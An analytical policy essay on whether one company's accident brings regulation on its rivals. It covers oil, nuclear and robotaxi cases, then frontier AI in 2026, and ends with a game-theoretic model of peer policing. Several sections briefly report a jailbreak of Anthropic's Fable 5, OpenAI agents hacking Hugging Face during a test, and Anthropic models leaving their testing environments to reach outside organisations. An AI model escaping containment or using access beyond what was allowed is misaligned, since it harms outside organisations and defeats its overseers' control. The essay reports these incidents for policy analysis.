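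After Uber's fatal crash, few rivals stopped testing, and some of those did so voluntarily. Boston asked two local start-ups, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, to stop testing on its streets, according to Insurance Journal (2018), though The Drive's *Nvidia suspends self driving car tests in response to Uber crash* says the city soon reportedly let nuTonomy resume. Nvidia and Toyota paused their own tests, and Toyota said the crash might upset its test drivers. Quartz reported in *Despite Uber's fatality, most carmakers are carrying on with self-driving tests* that most carmakers continued. Uber itself planned to return to the road elsewhere within months.

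General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had its accident in a state where regulators had far more authority over testing. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then ran over her and pinned her under a tire. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, but Waymo kept its permits. The agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds. KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* (2023) connects the misrepresentation charge to Cruise's failure to disclose full details of the collision.

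San Francisco tried to extend the response to Waymo. On the day the state suspended Cruise, the City Attorney repeated the city's request that the state's Public Utilities Commission reconsider the unlimited expansion it had granted Cruise and Waymo in August (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The following January, Waymo applied to carry paying passengers in Los Angeles and further down the San Francisco Peninsula. Five local bodies protested, and in February the commission briefly delayed the application. KTVU's *Waymo expansion into San Mateo, Los Angeles counties gets approved* attributes the delay to an injured cyclist and the concerns of local leaders. The commission's staff approved the expansion on 1 March 2024, five months after the Cruise accident. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002*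 (2024) explains that staff could decide only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements, so they had no authority to act on the protesters' calls for new rules and more local control.

China appears to have restricted its whole robotaxi industry after a failure at one company. In March 2026 around 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, stranding some passengers in fast-moving traffic. The next month Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that China had stopped issuing licences for new autonomous vehicles. According to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*, companies could not add cars, start pilot projects or enter new cities, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) adds that three agencies had met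 officials from the cities concerned and called for local reviews. Investors seem to have expected some effect on other companies. Baidu's shares fell 3.9 percent and its rivals' shares fell by less, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

### Why some restrictions reach everyone

Officials are more likely to restrict a whole industry if they think any company in it could have the next accident. In June 2010 nobody fully understood why BP's rig had failed. Feldman thought this was a poor reason to condemn the other rigs, while Salazar wanted them to wait until investigators had found the causes. In the Uber and Cruise cases, people quickly blamed one company's car, and in Cruise's case also its conduct afterwards. A company that hides the facts of an accident may protect its rivals, because it gives regulators a reason to punish it but not them.

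Regulators also need a trusted way to tell careful companies from careless ones. California already licensed each robotaxi company separately and could withdraw one licence. The Gulf's rigs had passed inspections too, but environmental groups that joined the lawsuit on the government's side accused the inspecting agency of incompetence and corruption. Feldman admitted that if the groups were right, compliance with the agency's rules might mean little. Japan's regulator had lost the public's trust in the same way. Both governments replaced a general halt with approvals for individual wells or reactors once they had new requirements to apply. When a halt is lifted case by case, a company has some reason to help its rivals meet the standard, but more reason to prove its own safety first and get back to work while they wait. Krafcik's remark about Herzberg shows how readily a competitor will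 distance itself from the company at fault.

Industry-wide restrictions also usually depended on someone having the authority to stop every company. Salazar controlled drilling in all federal waters, and Chinese ministries could instruct the cities that license robotaxis. American robotaxi companies answered mostly to states and cities, so a ban in one place left the others open. Legal authority did not guarantee a restriction, and Feldman blocked Salazar's first order for lack of evidence. Nor was it always needed, as Kan got Hamaoka shut down with only a request. Restrictions mostly affected activities that still needed permission, such as drilling a new well or adding cars to a fleet. Japan's reactors were vulnerable because they needed consent to restart after each inspection.

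The availability of substitutes explains less than one might expect. Human drivers could quickly have replaced the few robotaxis in Phoenix or San Francisco, so a general ban would have inconvenienced passengers little, yet neither Arizona nor California imposed one. Japan got nearly 30 percent of its electricity from reactors and gave them up anyway, burning much more imported fuel instead. Support for the industry may matter more. Ducey had courted driverless-car companies for years, and 81 organisations and individuals, including several groups for blind and disabled people, wrote to the California commission in favour of Waymo's expansion. Trout adds that a government may rescue an industry it considers critical instead of restricting it, though he thinks a bailout becomes less likely as the likelihood of a backlash rises. Salazar did not bail out the oil industry, but he let existing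 production in the Gulf continue.

Six cases cannot show how much each condition matters. Several conditions were present at once in the Gulf, where the cause was unknown, the inspectors were distrusted and one official could stop everybody. The cases can show that a condition is not essential. If the reports from China are right, a whole industry can be restricted without a death, and the Uber crash was fatal but did not lead to such a restriction. Because the cases were chosen for their different outcomes, a company cannot use them to estimate how likely a rival's accident is to lead to restrictions on its own business.

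Famous accidents are an even worse guide. People remember Three Mile Island and Fukushima partly because of what governments did afterwards, while many accidents that led only to an investigation and a fine are forgotten outside the industries concerned. Trout says airline crashes would be a useful comparison, but he discusses only nuclear accidents for lack of space. A fair estimate would list every serious accident in an industry and count how often other companies faced restrictions, with halts and lasting rules counted separately. Feldman asked whether the Exxon Valdez spill off Alaska in 1989 meant that all oil tankers were dangerous. Congress never stopped the other tankers, but in 1990 it required new ones to have double hulls.

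## Have AI companies been restricted because of a rival's failure?

In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models of Anthropic and then of its rival OpenAI. This was the closest American AI developers had come to regulatory spillover, although it began with a reported flaw rather than an accident.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, its first publicly available model in the class of Mythos. Mythos had strong hacking skills, and in April the company had shared it only with selected partners. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and reported it to the administration. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both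 models off for every customer because the ban covered even its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Dario Amodei that this shutdown was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the ban the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

Anthropic disputed the reason, saying that officials had given it only verbal evidence, that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. It warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised a letter of protest that nearly 150 security specialists signed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that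 Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's findings, also thought that nobody could release a new frontier model under the administration's reasoning.

Within two weeks OpenAI faced restrictions too. Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that the government had asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6, and in a memo the next day he wrote that officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Information. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. About 20 approved companies got access on 26 June.

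There is good evidence that GPT-5.6 would have drawn this attention whatever happened to Anthropic. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI said Sol, the most powerful version, had made its strongest gains in cybersecurity, and had described it as "competitive with" Mythos on an important test. OpenAI had also been showing the model to officials for about a month, so the talks began before the order against Anthropic.

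Pre-release reviews were also already planned. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could ask whether its model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Alarm over Mythos helped to produce this policy, so one company's advance did affect its rivals, but Mythos had not failed.

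Other evidence suggests that the clash with Anthropic made OpenAI's terms harsher. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners. On 22 June, two days before Altman spoke to his staff, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that rivalled Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found little political resistance to that release. If a model's hacking skill alone brought restrictions, officials should have objected to GPT-5.5-Cyber too, though OpenAI was offering it as part of its work with security companies and researchers.

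Reporters and analysts differed on the cause. The Decoder, a technology news site, thought the request for GPT-5.6 probably stemmed from the executive order. *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited reports of cybersecurity concerns similar to those behind the controls on Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI would have faced a review anyway, and that the dispute over Fable made it stricter. The dispute's effect is an inference from the timing and from OpenAI's surprise, since officials gave security as their reason.

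Anthropic had received a legal order, while OpenAI described its delay as voluntary. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a rival's product offline in one evening, so it had reason to treat a request as an order. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said in Fortune that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules.

Both restrictions were short. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 was on limited release for 13. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first fixes and asked for more. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026), and it began restoring access the next day. The Center also tested GPT-5.6, which went on general release on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026)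 reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* counted only these two interventions, so the industry-wide halt that Anthropic and Moussouris had feared had not happened.

### Washington after the Hugging Face break-in

More serious incidents followed. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also left their testing environments and gained access to outside organisations. By mid-September both companies had admitted to more such cases, most of them months old and previously unknown to the companies, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail.

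The administration that had taken Fable offline over a disputed jailbreak was much gentler with OpenAI. On 3 September, six weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI launched a more capable model, Astra, while admitting that its systems were becoming harder to monitor. Export controls may have suited the Fable case in June better, because officials then wanted to keep hacking tools away from foreigners, whereas the Hugging Face break-in happened because OpenAI lost control of its own agents during a test.

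The break-in led to a good deal of political activity. Most of it covered several companies, and none of it had produced a binding federal rule by early December.

| Federal action | Companies covered | Status | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Developers of the costliest and best-selling systems | In a House committee | The Hugging Face break-in |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Under revision in the House | Grew out of a draft from June |
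| Senate safety bill, September | Not settled | Under negotiation | Largely a resignation at Anthropic |
| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry, September | OpenAI | Opened | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs | Confirmed 30 September | Reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six signatories | Voluntary | Alarm over incidents at several labs |
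| Request for incident reports within 48 hours | Five frontier developers | A request from House Democrats | Concern about safety incidents |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest attempt to turn one company's failure into rules for its rivals. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported that day, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, that the bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if sold, earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and those that defied an emergency shutdown order could pay $20 million a day.

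But the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill exempts incidents inside structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. If Congress passed the bill as written, OpenAI's rivals would have new duties, even though OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have required it to report its own incident.

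Other measures had earlier or different origins. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, grew out of a draft its sponsors published in June. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), citing Semafor, reported that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill in September, and that people with knowledge of the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's resignation embarrassed Anthropic, but his warning was about the whole industry. It could lead to the same law that an accident would, but this is not regulatory spillover from an accident.

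The inquiries are also mixed evidence. Hawley's inquiry concerned only OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, was investigating several labs, but Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. An inquiry can be expensive even for a company that did nothing wrong, but it does not require the company to change its models.

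In the United States, the main binding safety rules for frontier developers are state laws. They apply to careful and careless companies alike, but they predate the July break-in, so it cannot have caused them. California's governor signed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. By June 2026, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown research centre, was citing laws in California, New York and Illinois as a good first step, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

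### Trump's accord and the new Congress

Trump refused to go further. In September he called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and said any slowdown would only benefit China. On 29 September he and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, announced an accord under which the companies would police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the event the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

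The accord covered companies with very different records, so it is a mild form of spillover. On 3 December the signatories agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses these dates faces embarrassment but no legal penalty, so the accord is closer to self-regulation than to backlash.

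In October Trump put Jay Clayton, his intelligence chief, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report, quotes Clayton as saying "the risk of not being first is high". His group has 120 days, until about the start of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will also review how the government learns of breaches and recommend ways to respond under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

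The November midterm elections changed the prospects for regulation more than any single incident had. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and House Democrats had already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI safety caucus on 19 November. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus's founders cited the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it to displace only weaker state laws and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

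It is hard to say how much of this was a reaction to the break-ins. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but because the question combined the two, the result doesn't show how much was fear of rogue models and how much was anger about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Those votes are a backlash against the whole industry, which a lab cannot avert by making its rivals' models safer.

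For comparison, the chip maker Nvidia was at the centre of a scandal that same November over its links to a Singapore data-centre company that allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. Members of both parties pressed for tighter export rules in the annual defence bill, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. These measures would also affect other chip makers, since Commerce had approved sales of AMD's chips to Chinese buyers and one proposal would ban all sales of the most advanced chips to China. But several of the export bills existed before the scandal, which mainly gave their supporters an opportunity to press for them.

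### Grok and the European ban

The best example so far of one AI company's conduct helping to bring about a rule for the whole industry comes from Europe. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X got xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. The first official responses targeted the company involved. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X.

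The European Union then changed the law for everyone. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, chiefly to simplify it and delay some of its duties. The proposal did not ban sexualised images of this kind, but Parliament and the member governments added a ban during the negotiations that followed the scandal. The amended law took effect in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and its bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material have applied since 2 December 2026.

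The order of events makes Grok a likely cause of the ban, but probably not the only one. Lawmakers had worried about "nudify" apps for years, and in May 2025 the United States passed a law requiring platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Grok showed that a mainstream chatbot could produce such images at scale, and Parliament could attach a ban to a law already under negotiation. Without the scandal, Europe might have waited for a later bill to impose one.

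The ban also shows that the stake companies share can be small. A company that already stopped its models from making such images has little to change and can still train and release new models. European lawmakers banned one abuse and, in the same negotiations, gave the industry more time to meet the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems.

### What a larger accident might bring

The 2026 incidents caused no known deaths, and people disagree about whether a disaster would lead to much tighter restrictions. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022) argues that it would. The pseudonymous post appeared in June 2022, before most of the public had used a chatbot, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. It imagines that a large technology company sells an AI agent that others put into infrastructure or military equipment, and that groups of these agents kill many people.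 Everyone would know whose product it was, and politicians would compete to condemn the company. The company would at least close its AI research, and Congress would create a regulator like the one for medicines. In lc's stronger version, AI companies would face obstacles like those facing a nuclear start-up.

The obvious objection was that Covid killed millions and led to little new protection against the next pandemic. lc replied that voters blame whoever allowed a reactor meltdown because they think it should never happen, whereas they see a pandemic as something that happens to them. Other commenters were less sure. One pointed out that some people suspect Covid came from a laboratory, and the dispute over its origin has weakened pressure for new rules. Another imagined an AI disaster in which experts disagree for a year about the cause and nobody ever learns which system was responsible.

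The events of 2026 only partly support lc. Investigators connected the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI within days, and two members of Congress had a bill ready two days after the company's disclosure. Having a clear culprit did lead to quick condemnation, but more than four months later no law had resulted. Another commenter, Bucky, predicted in 2022 that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation and a small one would not, and expected small ones to be more likely. That prediction fits 2026 best, but the lack of a law after a small accident doesn't show how Congress would respond to a large one.

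American officials' most common argument against restricting AI is competition with China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, responded to the GPT-5.6 delay by warning that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Trump made much the same argument in September. This concern explains why Trump opposes binding rules, but his administration still restricted two leading American labs in one month. If an accident frightened officials more than the Fable jailbreak did, fear of China might shorten the resulting restrictions but not prevent them.

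Downloadable models are a better reason to doubt that a crackdown would work. In the 2022 discussion, a commenter called TekhneMakre argued that AI is harder to ban than nuclear technology because anyone can buy the chips, copy the code and learn the skills at home. The spread of Chinese models since then strengthens the argument. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that two security evaluations found Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones in cybersecurity, and that people were using openly available Chinese models much more. Restricting American labs would leave those models in circulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, lists AI's many uses and the difficulty of detecting it among the usual objections to copying nuclear controls.

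These arguments apply less to the largest companies. Another 2022 commenter thought regulation would be "surprisingly effective" if only big corporations could afford the most dangerous systems, and for now that is true of the most capable American models. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its two models down, and Anthropic complied. A government could also prefer a partial crackdown to none, particularly if voters wanted to see it act. A frontier developer may therefore face more risk from a rival's accident than a small company that publishes a model for anyone to download.

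A government that depends on AI investment for growth may also be reluctant to impose a general halt. When the administration delayed GPT-5.6, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the delay "hugely bearish" for AI investments, and by September both OpenAI and Anthropic were hoping to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion. But the June order left Anthropic's other models available, so most customers could switch to those, just as existing oil wells kept producing after BP's spill. Economic dependence protects products already on sale better than it protects new releases, which account for much of a frontier developer's value.

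Politics after a disaster may also differ from politics today. Hatz describes research on the years 1944 to 1951, when the atomic bomb led governments to consider international control of nuclear technology. The plan failed as the Cold War set in, and the scholars concluded that such openings are brief. Lawmakers are therefore more likely to pass a bill in the weeks after an accident if they have already drafted it. Congress now has several such bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act.

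Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats. For these reasons, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) tells companies to expect more scrutiny but no "overnight federal AI code". WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects lawmakers to ask all frontier developers how they test their models and monitor them after release. A disaster could persuade enough Republicans to overcome the obstacles to legislation, so companies cannot be sure how quickly Congress will act.

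The executive branch can act quickly without a new law. Officials restricted Anthropic through export controls and OpenAI through a request. They published no criteria for either and offered no clear way to appeal. If a rival's model caused a serious accident in the next two years, the first restriction on other companies would probably come the same way. A careful developer would then have to persuade officials in a series of meetings that its model was different, as Anthropic tried to do for nearly three weeks in June.

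## When should fear of shared regulation make competitors police each other?

A careful developer could try to prevent a rival's accident instead of arguing with officials afterward. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on what it costs, how likely the accident is, and how much of the loss would fall on companies that did nothing wrong. A small model makes these conditions clearer.

### Five companies and one backlash

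Suppose an industry has five companies, and each has some chance of a serious accident over the next few years. An accident costs the company responsible L in damages, repairs and lost customers. It also sets off a backlash that costs every company, including the one responsible, B. There is only one backlash even if several accidents happen, because a government that has already imposed strict rules on every company has little left to add.

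One company now considers a precaution that would cut its own risk by d. It would save d × L on its own accidents. It would also avoid some of the cost of a backlash, but only if none of its rivals has an accident, because otherwise the backlash comes anyway. If Q is the chance that no rival has an accident, the company gains

d × (L + B × Q)

and the industry as a whole, with all five companies escaping the backlash, gains

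d × (L + 5 × B × Q).

Suppose an accident costs the company responsible $2 billion (L), and the regulatory backlash costs each of the five companies in the industry $10 billion (B). If each of the company's four rivals has a 10 percent chance of an accident, the chance that none of them has one (Q) is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A precaution that cuts the company's risk by two percentage points is then worth about $171 million to the company and $696 million to the industry. The four rivals receive the other $525 million, about $131 million each.

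If the precaution costs $300 million, it would be worth more than twice that to the industry, but the company would lose $129 million by paying for it. This gap gives its rivals a reason to change its mind through persuasion, payment or threats. The fear of backlash also helps without any peer pressure, because it makes the company willing to spend about four times the $40 million it would otherwise pay for the same precaution.

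These sums change a great deal with the rivals' own safety.

| Each rival's risk | Chance that no rival has an accident | Gain to the company | Gain to each rival | Gain to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $240m | $200m | $1,040m |
| 10% | 66% | $171m | $131m | $696m |
| 25% | 32% | $103m | $63m | $356m |
| 50% | 6% | $53m | $13m | $103m |

At 50 percent, at least one of the four rivals is almost certain to have an accident. A company then gains little by being careful, because it expects a backlash anyway, and its rivals gain little by pressing it to be careful. In this model, the fear works best when accidents are rare. Some AI executives reportedly expect a serious accident within a year, and a company that believes this has less reason to police its rivals than one that thinks the industry is fairly safe.

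### When a promise is enough

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied a similar problem in airline security. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it usually has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had traveled from Malta to the plane through Frankfurt and London.

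In their example, an airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own passengers' bags, and screening costs 185. If the other airline also screens, screening saves an expected 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is a 10 percent chance that it passes on a bomb. Screening is then worth only 180, because checking its own bags can't save a plane that the other airline's bag destroys. So either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, and each expects to lose 280.

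This is a coordination problem, in which each airline will do the right thing if it trusts the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by skipping the precaution whatever the other does. The $300 million precaution above is a prisoner's dilemma. If all five companies took it, each would save about $726 million. But even if four had already taken it, the fifth would gain only $183 million by joining them, so it would rather not pay. In such a case, companies won't keep a promise to take the precaution unless a company that breaks it faces consequences.

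Other precautions fit the airline pattern. Suppose a $2 billion safety programme cuts a company's risk from 50 percent to 10 percent. The programme is worth $3.4 billion to the company if its rivals have adopted it and about $1 billion if they haven't. In such cases, the companies mainly need a reliable way to check on one another.

In July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition on slowing the technology. The petition said that "intense competitive pressure" stopped any lab from slowing down alone. If chief executives would stop as soon as everyone else did, as Russell says of Amodei and Hassabis, they face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to say it would stop if others did, so such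 a statement does not settle which problem the companies face.

### What the numbers assume

In the model, any accident brings the full backlash, but the Uber and Cruise cases suggest that this is often false. If each accident had only a one-in-five chance of causing a backlash against the rest of the industry, the precaution would be worth about $77 million to the company and $224 million to the industry. Since it costs $300 million, it would not be worth buying even for the industry as a whole. The case for peer pressure therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that regulators punish other companies for one company's accident.

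It also assumes that rivals only lose from an accident, but they may pick up the failed company's customers, as Waymo hoped to do after Uber's crash. With rivals' risk at 10 percent, a competitor that expected to win about $6.6 billion of business from another company's accident would have no financial reason to prevent it.

Accidents are independent in the model, but AI developers build their systems in similar ways, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. If accidents tend to happen together, a company gains less by preventing only its own but has more reason to share a fix with everyone. All five companies in the model also know the risks, whereas no real developer can say whether its chance of a disaster is 1 percent or 20 percent.

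The totals leave out harm to the public, except for damages the responsible company has to pay. A precaution that costs the industry more than it saves may still greatly benefit the people it would protect, so even perfect policing among companies would fall short of the precautions a government should want.

### Why outsiders judge companies together

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (a 1993 working paper published as an article in 1996), Jean Tirole argued that members of a group share a reputation when outsiders can see each member's conduct only imperfectly. Outsiders who could see everything would judge each member by its own record, and if they could see nothing, no member could improve its reputation by behaving well.

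The same condition applies to a backlash, as the Cruise case suggested. The less a government knows about what happens inside AI labs, the more likely it is to restrict them all, and the larger their shared stake. But companies can't police conduct they can't see, so peer pressure is most likely when competitors know much more about each other than officials know about any of them.

This gives a careful company an alternative to policing its competitors. It can open itself to inspection so that officials can tell it apart from the others, and let the others face the consequences of their own conduct. Anthropic's preference for disclosure laws would suit this strategy, although disclosure might also shame careless companies into improving.

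Tirole's model contains honest people, who never cheat, dishonest people, who always do, and opportunists, who weigh the gain from cheating against the harm to their reputation. Employers or customers see only part of each person's record and infer the rest from the group's reputation. When the group has a good reputation, a clean record earns trust, so opportunists behave honestly. In a distrusted group a clean record earns little trust, so they cheat, which reinforces the distrust. The published article, Tirole (1996), concludes that new members may suffer for the "original sin" of their elders long after the elders have gone. In the working version, a brief crackdown on cheating may have no lasting effect. *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) adds that a group with a good reputation can keep it when conditions get worse, while a group with a bad one may not recover even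 when conditions improve.

If companies behave like Tirole's opportunists, they have the most reason to protect the industry's reputation while the public still thinks well of it. The public hostility that Amodei called "a crisis of trust" would weaken that reason, since a company gets less credit for being careful when people already expect the worst from every company in the industry.

Tirole also explains how a group can discipline its members when customers can't. A car buyer doesn't know which workers built the car, but the manufacturer can watch its workers and fire the bad ones. AI companies lack this power over each other because none can expel another from the industry.

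### An AI Three Mile Island and the unilateralist's curse

Trout, the advocate of compulsory insurance, applies this reasoning to frontier developers. He thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage all their reputations and could, in the extreme, cause an "AI winter", a long collapse of investment and interest in AI. He expects every developer to take too little care, because one that cuts corners keeps the savings while most of the damage falls on its competitors. In the model, this is the difference between $171 million and $696 million.

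He adds a problem that would remain even if every company were selfless, the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all want only the common good, someone will take the step more often than is best, because one person's misjudgment is enough.

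Suppose five companies can each build a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 41 percent. With twenty companies, it is 88 percent. The company that goes ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout argues that competition makes this worse because the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably also the one that worries least about the risks.

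Fear of regulation does little to stop a company that wrongly believes its system is safe, since that company does not expect an accident, let alone a backlash. Its rivals may be more worried, but they would have to show it their evidence or persuade it to defer to the majority, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. However, a rule of deferring to the majority also stops a company that is right when the rest are wrong. A reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support the rule.

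To solve both problems, Trout proposes an insurance company that the developers would own together and that the law would require them to join. Each developer would have a vote on its board, and so a say in the others' conduct. Kunreuther and Heal reach a similar result for two airlines. A single insurer covering both would insist that both screen their bags, whereas two separate insurers would each ignore the danger to the other's client.

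Trout doubts that making companies pay for one another's disasters would be enough. In 1975 Congress made American nuclear operators share the cost of any very large accident, but they would pay only after it happened. According to Trout, they did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so four years of shared liability had not produced peer pressure.

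### Who does the pressing?

Pressuring a careless company costs money too. Suppose it would take $100 million in engineers' time, legal fees and lost business to get the company to take the $300 million precaution. A rival that paid this alone would still come out $31 million ahead, but it would be $131 million ahead if another rival paid, so each has a reason to wait. If the pressure cost $200 million, no rival would pay for it alone, even though the four together would gain $525 million from the precaution. The rivals would face the same free-riding problem among themselves that they want the careless company to overcome.

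Competitors can police each other more easily when there are few of them. If there were twenty companies, each with a 10 percent risk, the precaution would still be worth about $580 million to the industry but only $27 million to each rival, and few would bother. By this measure frontier AI is a good candidate, with perhaps half a dozen leading American developers, though they have little influence over Chinese labs and publishers of downloadable models.

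Companies also need to see what the others are doing. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), developers have a reason to keep quiet about accidents in their own systems, because reporting one harms their reputation and they can't trust competitors to report theirs. The paper suggests that developers report anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators require reporting. It also proposes outside auditors, who can examine confidential material without passing it to a competitor. Using an outside auditor avoids some of the trouble that direct cooperation could cause under competition law, which can restrict agreements between rivals about what to sell and when.

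Knowing about bad conduct does little good without a way to penalize it. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could require screening and that its members could refuse bags from any airline that did not comply. This works because airlines need one another's passengers. AI labs depend less on each other, but they could withhold warnings about security flaws from an offending company or exclude it from joint bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Trout thinks has a "very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Some developers also sell rivals' models through their cloud services or hold shares in them, which gives them more leverage. A company can also go to the government, as Amazon did with the Fable jailbreak.

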